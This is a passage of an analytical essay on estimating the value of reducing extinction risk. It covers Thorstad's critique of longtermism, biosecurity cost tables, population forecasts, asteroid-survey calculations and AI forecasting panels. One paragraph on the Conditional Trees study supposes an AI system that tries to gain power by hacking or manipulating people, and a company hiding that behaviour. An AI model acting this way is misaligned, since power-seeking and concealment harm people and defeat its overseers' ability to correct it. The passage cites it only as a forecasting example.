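*High risk, low reward* leaves out an argument that many of Thorstad's critics consider important, that an advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Thorstad says in a footnote that this possibility raises too many questions for one paper. In the blog post *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell considers it one of two plausible routes to safety, since a well-designed AI might be much better at detecting threats than at creating them. The other is for humanity to spread so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach everyone. He thinks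 Thorstad is far too sure that interstellar settlement cannot happen within the next two thousand years.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, adds that the danger from superintelligent AI need not return every century. Either such a system can be built and would kill everyone, or not, and the danger ends once humanity has survived its arrival. If so, a high risk in this century is little evidence of a high risk in the fiftieth. The reply seems right about AI, but it does not cover engineered pandemics, which people could cause in any century when they have the tools.

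### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

Most actions affect only one source of danger. The extinction risk from all other causes, called the background risk, limits how much such an action can achieve, because someone saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad illustrates this with a much-cited 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity spending.

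Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to achieve a 1% relative cut in the risk of human extinction from biological threats. They assumed that a population of ten billion would otherwise last a million years, which puts 10¹⁶ life-years at stake. Under one of their three estimates, the risk is 2% per century, so the spending would lower it by 0.02 percentage points and save 2 × 10¹² life-years in expectation, at about 13 cents per life-year.

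Thorstad kept these inputs but included extinction from any cause, at a total risk of 20% or 1% per century. He did separate calculations for a programme that cuts biological risk in every century and one that cuts it only in this century.

| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Cut in every century, 20% total risk | Cut in this century only, 20% total risk | Cut in this century only, 1% total risk |
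|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad prints $5.00 and $13 in the top row, but his formulas give $0.50 and $25. The table uses the formulas' values.

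The original estimate assumes that preventing one extinction gains 10,000 centuries. If the total risk is a constant 20% per century, a cut in this century's risk alone gains five centuries, so the cost per life-year rises 2,000-fold. A cut in every century's risk gains the equivalent of 25 centuries, which raises the cost 400-fold. If the total risk is 1% per century, a permanent cut gains the equivalent of 10,000 centuries, as in the original estimate, so its cost per life-year hardly changes.

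Thorstad compares the results with the best global health programmes, which cost roughly $100 per life-year. If only benefits in this century count, the biosecurity programme costs more than that in every case but one, in which the biological risk is at least 0.5% and the total risk only 1%. In several of the other cases, it would still be cost-effective by the standards of many governments, which pay tens of thousands of dollars per life-year.

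The choice of biological risk estimate matters even more than the correction. One figure in the highest of the three sets of estimates is 12,500 times the smallest figure in the lowest set. If the biological risk is 2% and the total risk is 20%, the cost is $250 per life-year, which is 2.5 times the global health benchmark. Assuming that the same money achieves a 3% cut instead of 1% would reverse the ranking. The 1% is itself an assumption, and how to estimate it is a separate problem.

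### How many people there will be

Estimates such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives come from multiplying the number of people a place could support by the time for which it could support them. Thorstad objects that populations do not necessarily grow as large as their environment can support. Worldwide, women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. In most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall.

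Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who found that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing drove humanity extinct. MacAskill's figure for an Earth that stays habitable for 500 million years is 5 × 10¹⁶ people. If 30 billion more people would be born, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth about 30 million future lives, which is less than four times the number of present lives it saves.

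One objection is that groups with many children will make up a growing share of humanity until the population rises again. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, that children often do not share their parents' wish for large families, and that the change would take centuries. Others expect technology to make raising children easier, but Thorstad points out that washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours have not stopped the decline in fertility.

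This charge is the weakest refutation of the three, though it raises the most practical question. Nobody can forecast birth rates a thousand years ahead, and the 30 billion figure holds only if fertility stays low in every one of those centuries. In the blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that a 1% chance that people do fill the available space would lower the expected number of lives only a hundredfold, which is tiny compared with the numbers involved. The objection has most force against someone who already expected a population of a few tens of billions.

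### A small credence in a long future

Bentham's Bulldog answers all three objections with the same reasoning. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before then, the value of preventing an extinction falls by a factor of 100. If an estimate of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still 10⁴⁸.

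Chappell (2025) argues more generally, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that a single model with an enormous stake can dominate an expected value, because expected value is an average over all the models a person finds credible. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but to show that the expected stake is small, he would have to argue that the hypothesis has a vanishingly low probability. Chappell allows one exception, when an equally credible scenario has an equally large stake of the opposite sign.

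How much a 1% credence achieves depends on the scenario. Take someone who is 99% sure that the risk is 20% per century for ever, and gives 1% to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and leaves a risk of 0.1%. Getting through this century is then worth

0.99 × 5v + 0.01 × 801v ≈ 13v

That is less than three times the original 5v. But if the later risk is one in a million, the 1% scenario alone contributes about 8,000v, and the rest adds very little by comparison. Chappell's principle is correct, but a small credence in a moderately safe future changes the value little. To make a large difference, the credence must be in a future about a thousand times safer.

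In the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad calls these replies the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that critics assign the 1% without arguing for it. He points out that anyone can name scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis that his critics need combines several claims: risk is now 10% to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay there without exception for a million years or longer. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

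He also warns that each use of the reply shrinks the stake. Someone who assigns a 1% chance to each of three claims, one about future safety, one about population and one about something else, multiplies the stake by a millionth. That reduces Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹⁰, about the number of people alive today, though it would take 21 such claims to reduce 10⁵² lives that far.

Chappell replied in a comment that he was using 1% to illustrate how expected value works. He added that the paper he was criticising had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", and that this is no reason to give it a negligible probability. He finds the Christmas carols far less credible. Chappell is right about the logic. The two still disagree about how probable a time of perils is. Thorstad has not shown that the probability is as low as 10⁻¹⁵, and Chappell has only sketched his two routes to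 safety.

A commenter on Chappell's post argued that giving 10% to a very long future also sounds overconfident, because it implies that extinction in some distant century, once humanity has reached it, is almost impossible. The commenter withdrew the argument after seeing that the expected future is infinite even if the risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. Infinity is misleading here, because the sum can grow very slowly. If the risk is one half in this century, one third in the next, one quarter in the one after and so on, the expected number of centuries over Bostrom's billion years is only about 16. If it falls as one half, one quarter, one sixth and so on, the expected number is about 3,600. Both patterns start with the same risk and look equally modest, and nobody has evidence to distinguish them.

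### How long an effect lasts

Preventing extinction this century has lasting value only if its effect is not undone later. Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future, and the challenge is that those effects may be too hard to predict. Tarsney considers efforts to put the world into a better state that then persists. He uses cautious numbers and assumes that people should maximise expected value and that total welfare is what counts.

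The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper compares two donors who each spend $1 million. One funds public health in poor countries and gains 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. The other funds pandemic-prevention research, which raises by p the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Later events may cancel this second gain. Humanity might die out anyway, or the world might have reached the same good state without the donation, for example because a new civilisation replaced the old one. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the chance that the donation still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

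In the first version of the model, people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e^(−rt) dt

where vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth (6 billion life-years), vₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star (300 million) and n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years at speed s. To get p, Tarsney works out that $1 million buys 20,000 hours of labour, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in a thousand years. He sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which amounts to assuming that all of that work would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

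With these numbers, the research is more valuable than public health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Halving r multiplies the value of the research by about 16, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time while settlement remains within the galaxy. The astronomer Martin Rees estimated a 50% chance that civilisation collapses this century. If that risk is constant, it corresponds to 0.0069 a year, about fifty times the threshold.

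The speed of settlement matters too. Thorstad supposes that settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on to the next star, about five light years away. In that case they spread at 0.5% of the speed of light, and r must be below 0.0000145 a year, or 0.145% a century.

In the second version, people never leave Earth, and the expected value is pvₑ/r, the same formula as δv/r in Thorstad's model. On the numbers above, the research does more expected good than public health only if r is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, roughly one in a million per century. This result is unfavorable to longtermism mostly because p is so small. In a footnote, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares other estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures imply a p between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each $1 million, and an estimate by Benjamin Todd implies 10⁻⁷. With 8 × 10⁻¹⁰,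 the research beats public health if r is below about 5% a century. With 10⁻⁷, it would save 820 of the people now alive in expectation, against 333 for public health, so it would be justified without counting future generations.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about r and about which version of the model is right. This greatly raises the expected value of the research because, as Chappell explains, most of the average comes from scenarios in which humanity spreads through space and almost nothing ever cancels the gain. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which not everyone accepts as a basis for choice.

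### What depends on totalism

Every figure in this section that includes future lives assumes totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, so that an extra good life makes the world better. Thorstad and Tarsney adopt totalism to test the case for longtermism under an assumption that favours it. They disagree with Bostrom's figures about how many future lives to expect.

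Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson, hold instead that there is no reason to create people just because they would be happy. On that view, preventing extinction gains nothing for people who would otherwise never exist, so δv/r, the time of perils and the population forecasts no longer matter. The comparison by present lives doesn't change, and a $1 billion action still breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by one in 41,000.

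Views between these two give survival some extra weight. Some people care about achievements in science and the arts, as Parfit noted, and others about traditions and projects that extinction would leave unfinished. None of these values obviously grows with the number of people, so none supports multiplying by 10¹⁶. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters as much as the lives of everyone now alive would double the stake and halve the break-even reduction, to one in 82,000. That would change some decisions, but it is still a far larger reduction than one in 50 billion.

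Totalism also allows the sum to be negative. If lives in the average future century contained more suffering than happiness, v would be negative, and preventing extinction today would do harm in proportion to the length of the future. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that space settlement could put an astronomical amount at stake, but grants that most settlements might become dystopias or spread wild animals that suffer. The credence that v is positive therefore matters as much as the credence that the future is long.

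If Geruso and Spears are right that only 20 to 30 billion people remain to be born, a totalist could do more good by raising birth rates than by preventing extinction, since the Earth could support many more people than that. Thorstad thinks the difference could be several orders of magnitude. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people would give little weight to raising birth rates, but would still have reason to protect the 8.2 billion people now alive from extinction.

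## How the effect of an action on extinction risk is estimated

Whether an action is better than buying bed nets depends on δ, the amount by which it reduces the probability of extinction. Most people who make the comparison assume a value for δ. Gowers supposed a cut of 0.1 percentage points, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk. Better-founded values are hard to get because δ compares what happens with the action to what happens without it, and only one of the two ever happens.

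Even a trial of the kind that works for vaccines and bed nets would need a great many worlds. Suppose someone could make copies of this one, found a mathematical institute in half of them and count how many in each half die out. With n worlds in each half, chance alone makes the difference between the two extinction rates vary by about √(2p(1 − p)/n), its standard error, where p is the extinction risk. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For that, the true effect has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

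n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / δ²

If the risk is 10% and the action changes it by 0.1 percentage points (δ), the experimenter would need about 1.4 million worlds in each half. A trial of a drug that cut deaths from 10% to 5% would need only about 560 patients in each group. Because the number of worlds needed is inversely proportional to δ², detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many worlds. The experimenter would need 2.4 billion worlds in each half to detect a reduction of one in 41,000, which is the break-even reduction for a $1 billion action.

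Humanity's survival would be almost no evidence that an action had slightly reduced extinction risk. For example, an institute might raise the chance that people are still alive in 2100 from 90% to 90.1% if it works. If people are alive then, the odds that the institute worked should rise by about 0.1%, because 90.1% is about 1.001 times 90%.

Trials can still measure intermediate outcomes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a post that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, suggests comparing applicants who narrowly won a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. If the fellows go on to do more safety research, the fellowship probably caused some of the difference. But there are few such programmes and most are small. Someone would also have to estimate how much an extra researcher lowers the probability of extinction, which no trial can measure. People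 who estimate δ have four main ways of doing so without such a measurement.

### Past frequencies and the asteroid survey

For asteroids, part of δ is estimated from the record of past impacts, which suggests that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, or 1 in 1.5 million per century. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to look for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. By 2012, at a cost of $71 million, it had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide and, across 99% of the sky, all of those at least 10 km wide.

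Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate how much this reduced extinction risk, using inputs from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*. They assume that 1% of such impacts would cause extinction, and that an early warning would let people avert 5% of those extinctions by deflecting the asteroid or stocking bunkers with food. The survey's effect is then

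1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in three billion. That is roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. What this is worth depends on the stake:

| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive today) | 0.000004 | $26 million |
| 10¹⁴ (humanity stays on Earth for a million years) | 0.05 | $2,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (a small chance of settling the solar system) | 500 | 20 cents |

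The 20 cents is close to the 14 cents that Thorstad quotes. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at $4,000, so the survey is twice as cost-effective as bed nets even on their smallest estimate of the number of future people. If only people now alive count, the survey is thousands of times less cost-effective than bed nets.

The evidence for this δ is about as good as for any other, but only the frequency comes from observation. Newberry calls the 5% a "place-holder" and notes that nobody has averted an impact. The cost is also uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill use $71 million, while Newberry thinks $600 million is a reasonable total once later spending is included, which makes the cost per life saved more than eight times as high.

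Leaving out a factor can distort an estimate more than getting one wrong. Newberry also estimates the value of spending $1.2 billion to find the few large asteroids that may remain, and gets a cost of just under $1,800 per life if humanity stays on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply about $3.3 million per life. Newberry treats the 1 in 150 million chance of a large impact as the chance of extinction, which leaves out the 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction. Newberry also assumes that finding the asteroids would remove the whole risk, rather than 5% of it. Together, these two omissions lower the estimated cost per life by a factor of 2,000.

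People can also easily confuse learning about a risk with reducing it. The estimated chance of a large impact in the next century was 1 in 1.5 million before the survey and about 1 in 150 million afterwards. Nearly all of that fall happened because astronomers looked and found nothing on a collision course, and humanity would have been just as safe if nobody had looked. The survey's benefit was the small chance that it would find an asteroid on a collision course and that people would then do something about it. Using the fall in estimated risk as δ would overstate the survey's effect twentyfold.

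The method needs a long record of similar events. Such a record exists for asteroids and volcanoes but not for engineered pandemics or AI, which Ord estimates account for most of the risk.

### Dividing up the effect of a whole field

When there is no historical record to estimate from, people often guess how much a whole field of work reduces the risk, then divide by its funding or number of workers. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a rough guess that spending $100 billion would cut the risk over the next century by one percentage point. At that rate, each reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $1 billion, and saving the lives of people now alive would cost about $1,000 each.

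*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* applies the method to AI safety research, with four inputs:

- The field has reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points.
- Between 300 and 10,000 people work in it.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for three to seven years on average.

The resulting cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per 0.01 points. The author prefers to start from the whole field because its total effect is large enough to have an intuition about, while a single researcher's effect is too small to picture. But the answer still depends mostly on intuition. The first input covers a 200-fold range, and the author chose its upper end by judging that 5% was definitely too high and that 2% seemed reasonable.

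The estimate also depends on how one averages over such a range. In the post's simulations, the median cost is $27 million per 0.01 points and the mean cost is $94 billion. The mean is so high because the field achieved almost nothing in a few simulations, which made the cost per 0.01 points enormous. A donor with $1 million should average the amount of risk that the money removes across the same simulations, which is 0.00136 points. That works out to $7.4 million per 0.01 points, about a thirteen-thousandth of the mean cost.

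Dividing a field's total effect by the number of people in it gives the average effect. Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, the difference one more person makes. The two differ whenever early recruits take the most useful work. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected on these grounds to an estimate based on the average, arguing that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have.

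*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* puts numbers on the difference. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If 350 people have together reduced the risk by 10 percentage points, the average is 286 microdooms each. The post then supposes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce and would reach 20 points with 100,000 people:

reduction = 0.20 × ln n / ln 100,000

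At 350 people, this curve gives a total risk reduction of about 10 points, in line with the first assumption, but one more person adds only 49 microdooms. On this kind of curve, the average effect per person is always ln n times the marginal effect, or about six times at 350 people and seven times at 1,100. In a third model, where going from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points in a straight line, an extra person adds 10 microdooms. Counting only people now alive, that saves 82,000 expected lives, compared with 2.3 million for the average effect of the 350.

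The average can also be far from what a typical researcher achieves. If a tenth of researchers do 90% of the good, the mean is 286 microdooms averted per researcher and the median is 31. All of these numbers depend on the guess that the field has cut the risk by 10 percentage points, five times the largest reduction that *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* allows.

The marginal effect can be larger than the average. If a treaty needs all three of the organisations working on it, the marginal effect of each is the whole treaty, and their effects add up to three treaties. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's marginal effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here it gives each organisation a third of the credit. The *Thresholds* post recommends a cruder method, which is to scale an estimate down in proportion to the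 number of people whose work was needed.

### What 0.01 percentage points cost

Published estimates of the cost of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points range from $1 million to $100 billion. The low figure comes from a commenter on *Thresholds 1*, who thought that work on slowing down AI could easily achieve the cut for that amount. The high figure comes from Lewis, who supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of a one-in-10,000 annual risk. 80,000 Hours considers Lewis too pessimistic, mainly because he put the risk for the whole century at only 1%. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and think that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which works out to $10 billion per 0.01 points. They say that their estimate has no hard quantitative evidence behind it and is meant to be conservative.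 With the 5% risk that was the median in surveys they cite, the same money would reduce the risk fifty times as much.

If only people now alive count and a charity can save a life for $5,000, spending $4.1 billion to cut extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points saves as many lives in expectation as giving the money to the charity.

| Source of the estimate | Cost per 0.01 points | Cost per present life |
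|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *Thresholds 1* | $1 million | $1 |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,500 |
| 80,000 Hours | $1 billion | $1,200 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $10 billion | $12,000 |
| Lewis | $100 billion | $122,000 |

Some of the hundred-thousand-fold spread is justified, because the estimates concern different kinds of work and most of them cover existential risk as a whole, which makes the cost per life too low. But none of the estimates is based on a measured effect, and their range includes the $4.1 billion line, so someone could pick an estimate from the table to support either conclusion.

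People also mix these costs with figures for what a reduction in risk would be worth. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) asked members of the effective altruism movement how much money they would exchange for a 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. A contributor called Linch answered $100 million to $1 billion. Linch was comfortable funding work at $100 million, wanted more research before paying $300 million unless the grant was urgent, and leaned against paying $1 billion. This range was a threshold for spending a limited budget, and Linch reached it partly by working backwards from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding. In 2022 Linch added that the numbers were off-the-cuff, that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower, and that other people should not base large decisions on them.

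Other figures are higher because they compare reducing extinction risk with global health work. One respondent's $3.5 billion was the value of the present lives that a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would save, and Open Philanthropy's $20 billion was also a price at which such a reduction would beat global health work. A donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety needs that kind of figure, but a donor choosing between two AI safety projects should fund whichever reduces the risk more cheaply. A project that costs $3 billion per 0.01 points beats bed nets but is still a bad buy if another project would achieve the same reduction for $30 million.

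Arithmetic errors also occur when such numbers pass from one list to another. The *Thresholds* post cites default inputs from the research group Rethink Priorities, a 0.6-point reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts them to between $1.6 million and $4 million per 0.01 points. The correct result is $133 million to $333 million.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

A more detailed method breaks the action's effect into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Each one has to be conditional on the steps before it, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. For a research project on AI safety, a chain might look like this:

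| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| The project produces a technique that works in tests | 30% |
| AI companies adopt it | 10% |
| It still works on much more capable systems | 20% |
| It stops a failure that would have caused extinction | 5% |
| Nobody else would have found it in time | 30% |

The product is 0.00009, or about one in 11,000. If the project cost $1 billion, that would be well above the break-even level of one in 41,000.

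The estimate is imprecise because each probability in the chain is uncertain. If each of the five could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from one in 2.7 million to one in 46, a range that covers nearly every view of the project.

Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. If the errors in the five links are independent, and each link's 95% range extends a factor of three either way, the 95% range for their product extends a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5) either way. The project's effect would then lie between one in 130,000 and one in 950, which still includes the break-even point. But errors are rarely independent when one person guesses all five links. Someone who is too hopeful about a project is likely to be too hopeful about each of its steps, and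 the total error then approaches a factor of 243.

The structure of the chain also biases the estimate. A chain follows one route, so it leaves out the project's other benefits, such as training people who later solve a different problem. It also encourages people to add steps, and each step multiplies the total by a number below one. Someone who splits "companies adopt it" into four stages and gives each a cautious 50% will get about 6%, even if they would have said 30% when asked about adoption as a whole.

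Breaking an estimate into a chain of inputs lets other people check each one. Hassan (2026), in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, used a chain to compare a career in AI safety with giving to GiveWell's charities. Its inputs included the probability of an AI catastrophe, the share of the risk that researchers remove each time their total effort doubles, one person's part of that effort, and the chance that nobody equally good would take the job. Hassan estimated that the career does as much good as donating about $5 million a year. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, pointed out in a comment that the 0.75% probability of catastrophe attributed to the group should have been 25%. Hassan replied that he could not remember where the 0.75% had come from. The corrected input is 33 times as high, which makes the final estimate 33 times as high too.

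The commenter could make that correction only because Samotsvety had published a forecast to compare with. Nobody can correct the share of risk removed per doubling in the same way, because nobody has studied it. Hassan assumed 5%, and found that plausible values could make the whole field worth 0.03 percentage points or 3. The final estimate looks like the product of several pieces of research, but its size depends mostly on this one unstudied input.

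### Conditional forecasts

A fourth approach is to ask forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe under two conditions and compare the answers. The largest recent example is the panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked them to imagine a slow scenario for AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

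| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By 2100 the gap in risk between the rapid and slow paths is eight percentage points. A policy that slowed AI from the rapid path to the slow one would not necessarily reduce the risk by that much. In a population of 8.2 billion, an eight-point reduction would save more than 65 million expected lives even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity.

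The conclusion doesn't follow, because a world in which progress turns out to be rapid probably differs from a slow one in other ways too. Suppose that governments are equally likely to compete over AI or to cooperate, and that the chance of catastrophe is 11% if they compete and 1% if they cooperate, however fast AI develops. Suppose also that progress is rapid in 90% of competitive worlds and in 10% of cooperative ones. Then

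- if progress is rapid, the risk is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- if progress is slow, the risk is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are the panel's medians, but in this example the speed of progress does not affect the risk. A law that slowed AI without making governments cooperate would therefore not reduce the risk. In a competitive world, a treaty that made them cooperate would reduce it by ten percentage points, even if progress stayed rapid.

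Probably some, but not all, of the eight points are causal. In their written answers, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But the forecasts don't show how many of the points are causal, and the institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

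Even if the whole gap were causal, it would not be the effect of any policy, since a policy only changes how likely each scenario is. In an earlier round of the panel, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). A measure that lowered this to 22% and raised the chance of slow progress by the same amount would reduce the risk by 0.01 × 8, or 0.08 points. According to the same post, the slow scenario already assumed a good deal of progress, so the conditions did not cover everything that might happen. A smaller technical problem is that the median expert under one condition may not be the same person as under the other, so the gap between the medians may not be the gap that a typical expert believes in.

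An event can be good evidence about extinction risk even if preventing it would not reduce that risk. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then said how much each outcome would shift their forecasts. One of the more informative events was AI developers having to disable a system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it had tried to gain power by means such as hacking or manipulating people. Such an event would make many people more worried, but if a company prevented it by hiding the system's behaviour, the danger would be the same and the public would know less. The event might even lower the risk by leading governments to act.

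The study tested a way to find informative questions. Those it produced that were due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But a question whose answer would greatly change people's beliefs is worth watching, which doesn't mean the outcome is worth trying to change. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that their sample was small, that the forecasters made very quick judgements about very unlikely events, and that the experts were all already highly concerned about AI.

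A better question would make the policy the condition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change it. They recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investments or diplomatic choices. This comes closer to estimating δ but has the same problem. Governments tend to pass strict AI laws when they are already alarmed, so a forecaster may give a higher risk "if the law passes" than "if it fails", even if the law reduces the risk. The question could avoid this by asking the forecaster to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. The difference between the two forecasts would then reflect only the law's effect. It would still be a judgement about something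 nobody has observed, and its value would depend on how good forecasters are at such judgements.

### When the difference is easier to estimate than the risk

People who disagree wildly about the probability of extinction can still agree about δ. Suppose that a programme would eliminate one source of danger, which causes extinction with probability a, while every other source together has a background risk of b. If the sources are independent, the total risk without the programme is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and with it the total is b. The difference is

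δ = a(1 − b)

If a is 0.1%, the programme cuts the risk by 0.099 percentage points when the background risk is 1%, and by 0.05 points when it is 50%. A fifty-fold difference in the background estimate therefore produces only about a twofold difference in δ, because most of the error appears in the total risk both with and without the programme, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is why Greaves and MacAskill can estimate the effect of an asteroid survey without first settling how large the risk from AI is.

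The background risk cancels out only because the programme's effect does not depend on it. If a programme instead removes a share of the baseline risk, any error in the baseline estimate carries over into δ, the change in extinction probability, and the baseline is harder to estimate than the share removed.

Subtracting one separately made forecast from another usually goes badly. If each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the difference is

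σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If forecasts are typically wrong by five percentage points, then even with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the error in the difference between two of them is 2.2 points, which is 22 times as large as Gowers's 0.1. Bringing the error down to 0.1 points would take a correlation of 0.9998. Two forecasters working separately won't achieve that, and neither will one forecaster answering on two different days. Estimating a small δ therefore requires reasoning about the change itself, by asking which events the action would prevent and how likely they are, instead of subtracting one estimate of the total risk from another.

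An action's side effects don't cancel out either, because they occur only if somebody takes the action. Better safety mathematics might cut the risk by 0.1 points directly, but it might also make AI easier to sell and so speed up its development. One commenter on Hassan's post believes much past safety research did this. If that side effect could add anywhere from 0 to 0.3 points of risk, it matters more than the direct effect, and even a perfect estimate of the direct effect would not show whether the work made extinction less likely. The asteroid survey has few side effects of this kind, so its δ of one in three billion is in some ways better founded than a δ for AI research that is a million times larger.

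## What follows if the argument behind an estimate is wrong

The asteroid survey's estimated effect of one in three billion is the product of three numbers, and it is correct only if those were the right numbers to multiply. Newberry left two factors out of a similar estimate, which made the cost per life 2,000 times too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that such mistakes matter most when the calculated probability is very small.

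Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have worked out how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound. They cannot have included the chance that they made a mistake without noticing. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". The probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

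where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening even if there is one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion, or that the catastrophe was impossible, the answer would still be one in a million.

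Allowing for error will almost always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because a probability cannot fall below zero and nearly any value someone gives to P(X|¬A) will be higher. Likewise, it lowers an estimate extremely close to 100%, but it hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as easily make an estimate too high as too low, but this is not true of estimates so close to zero.

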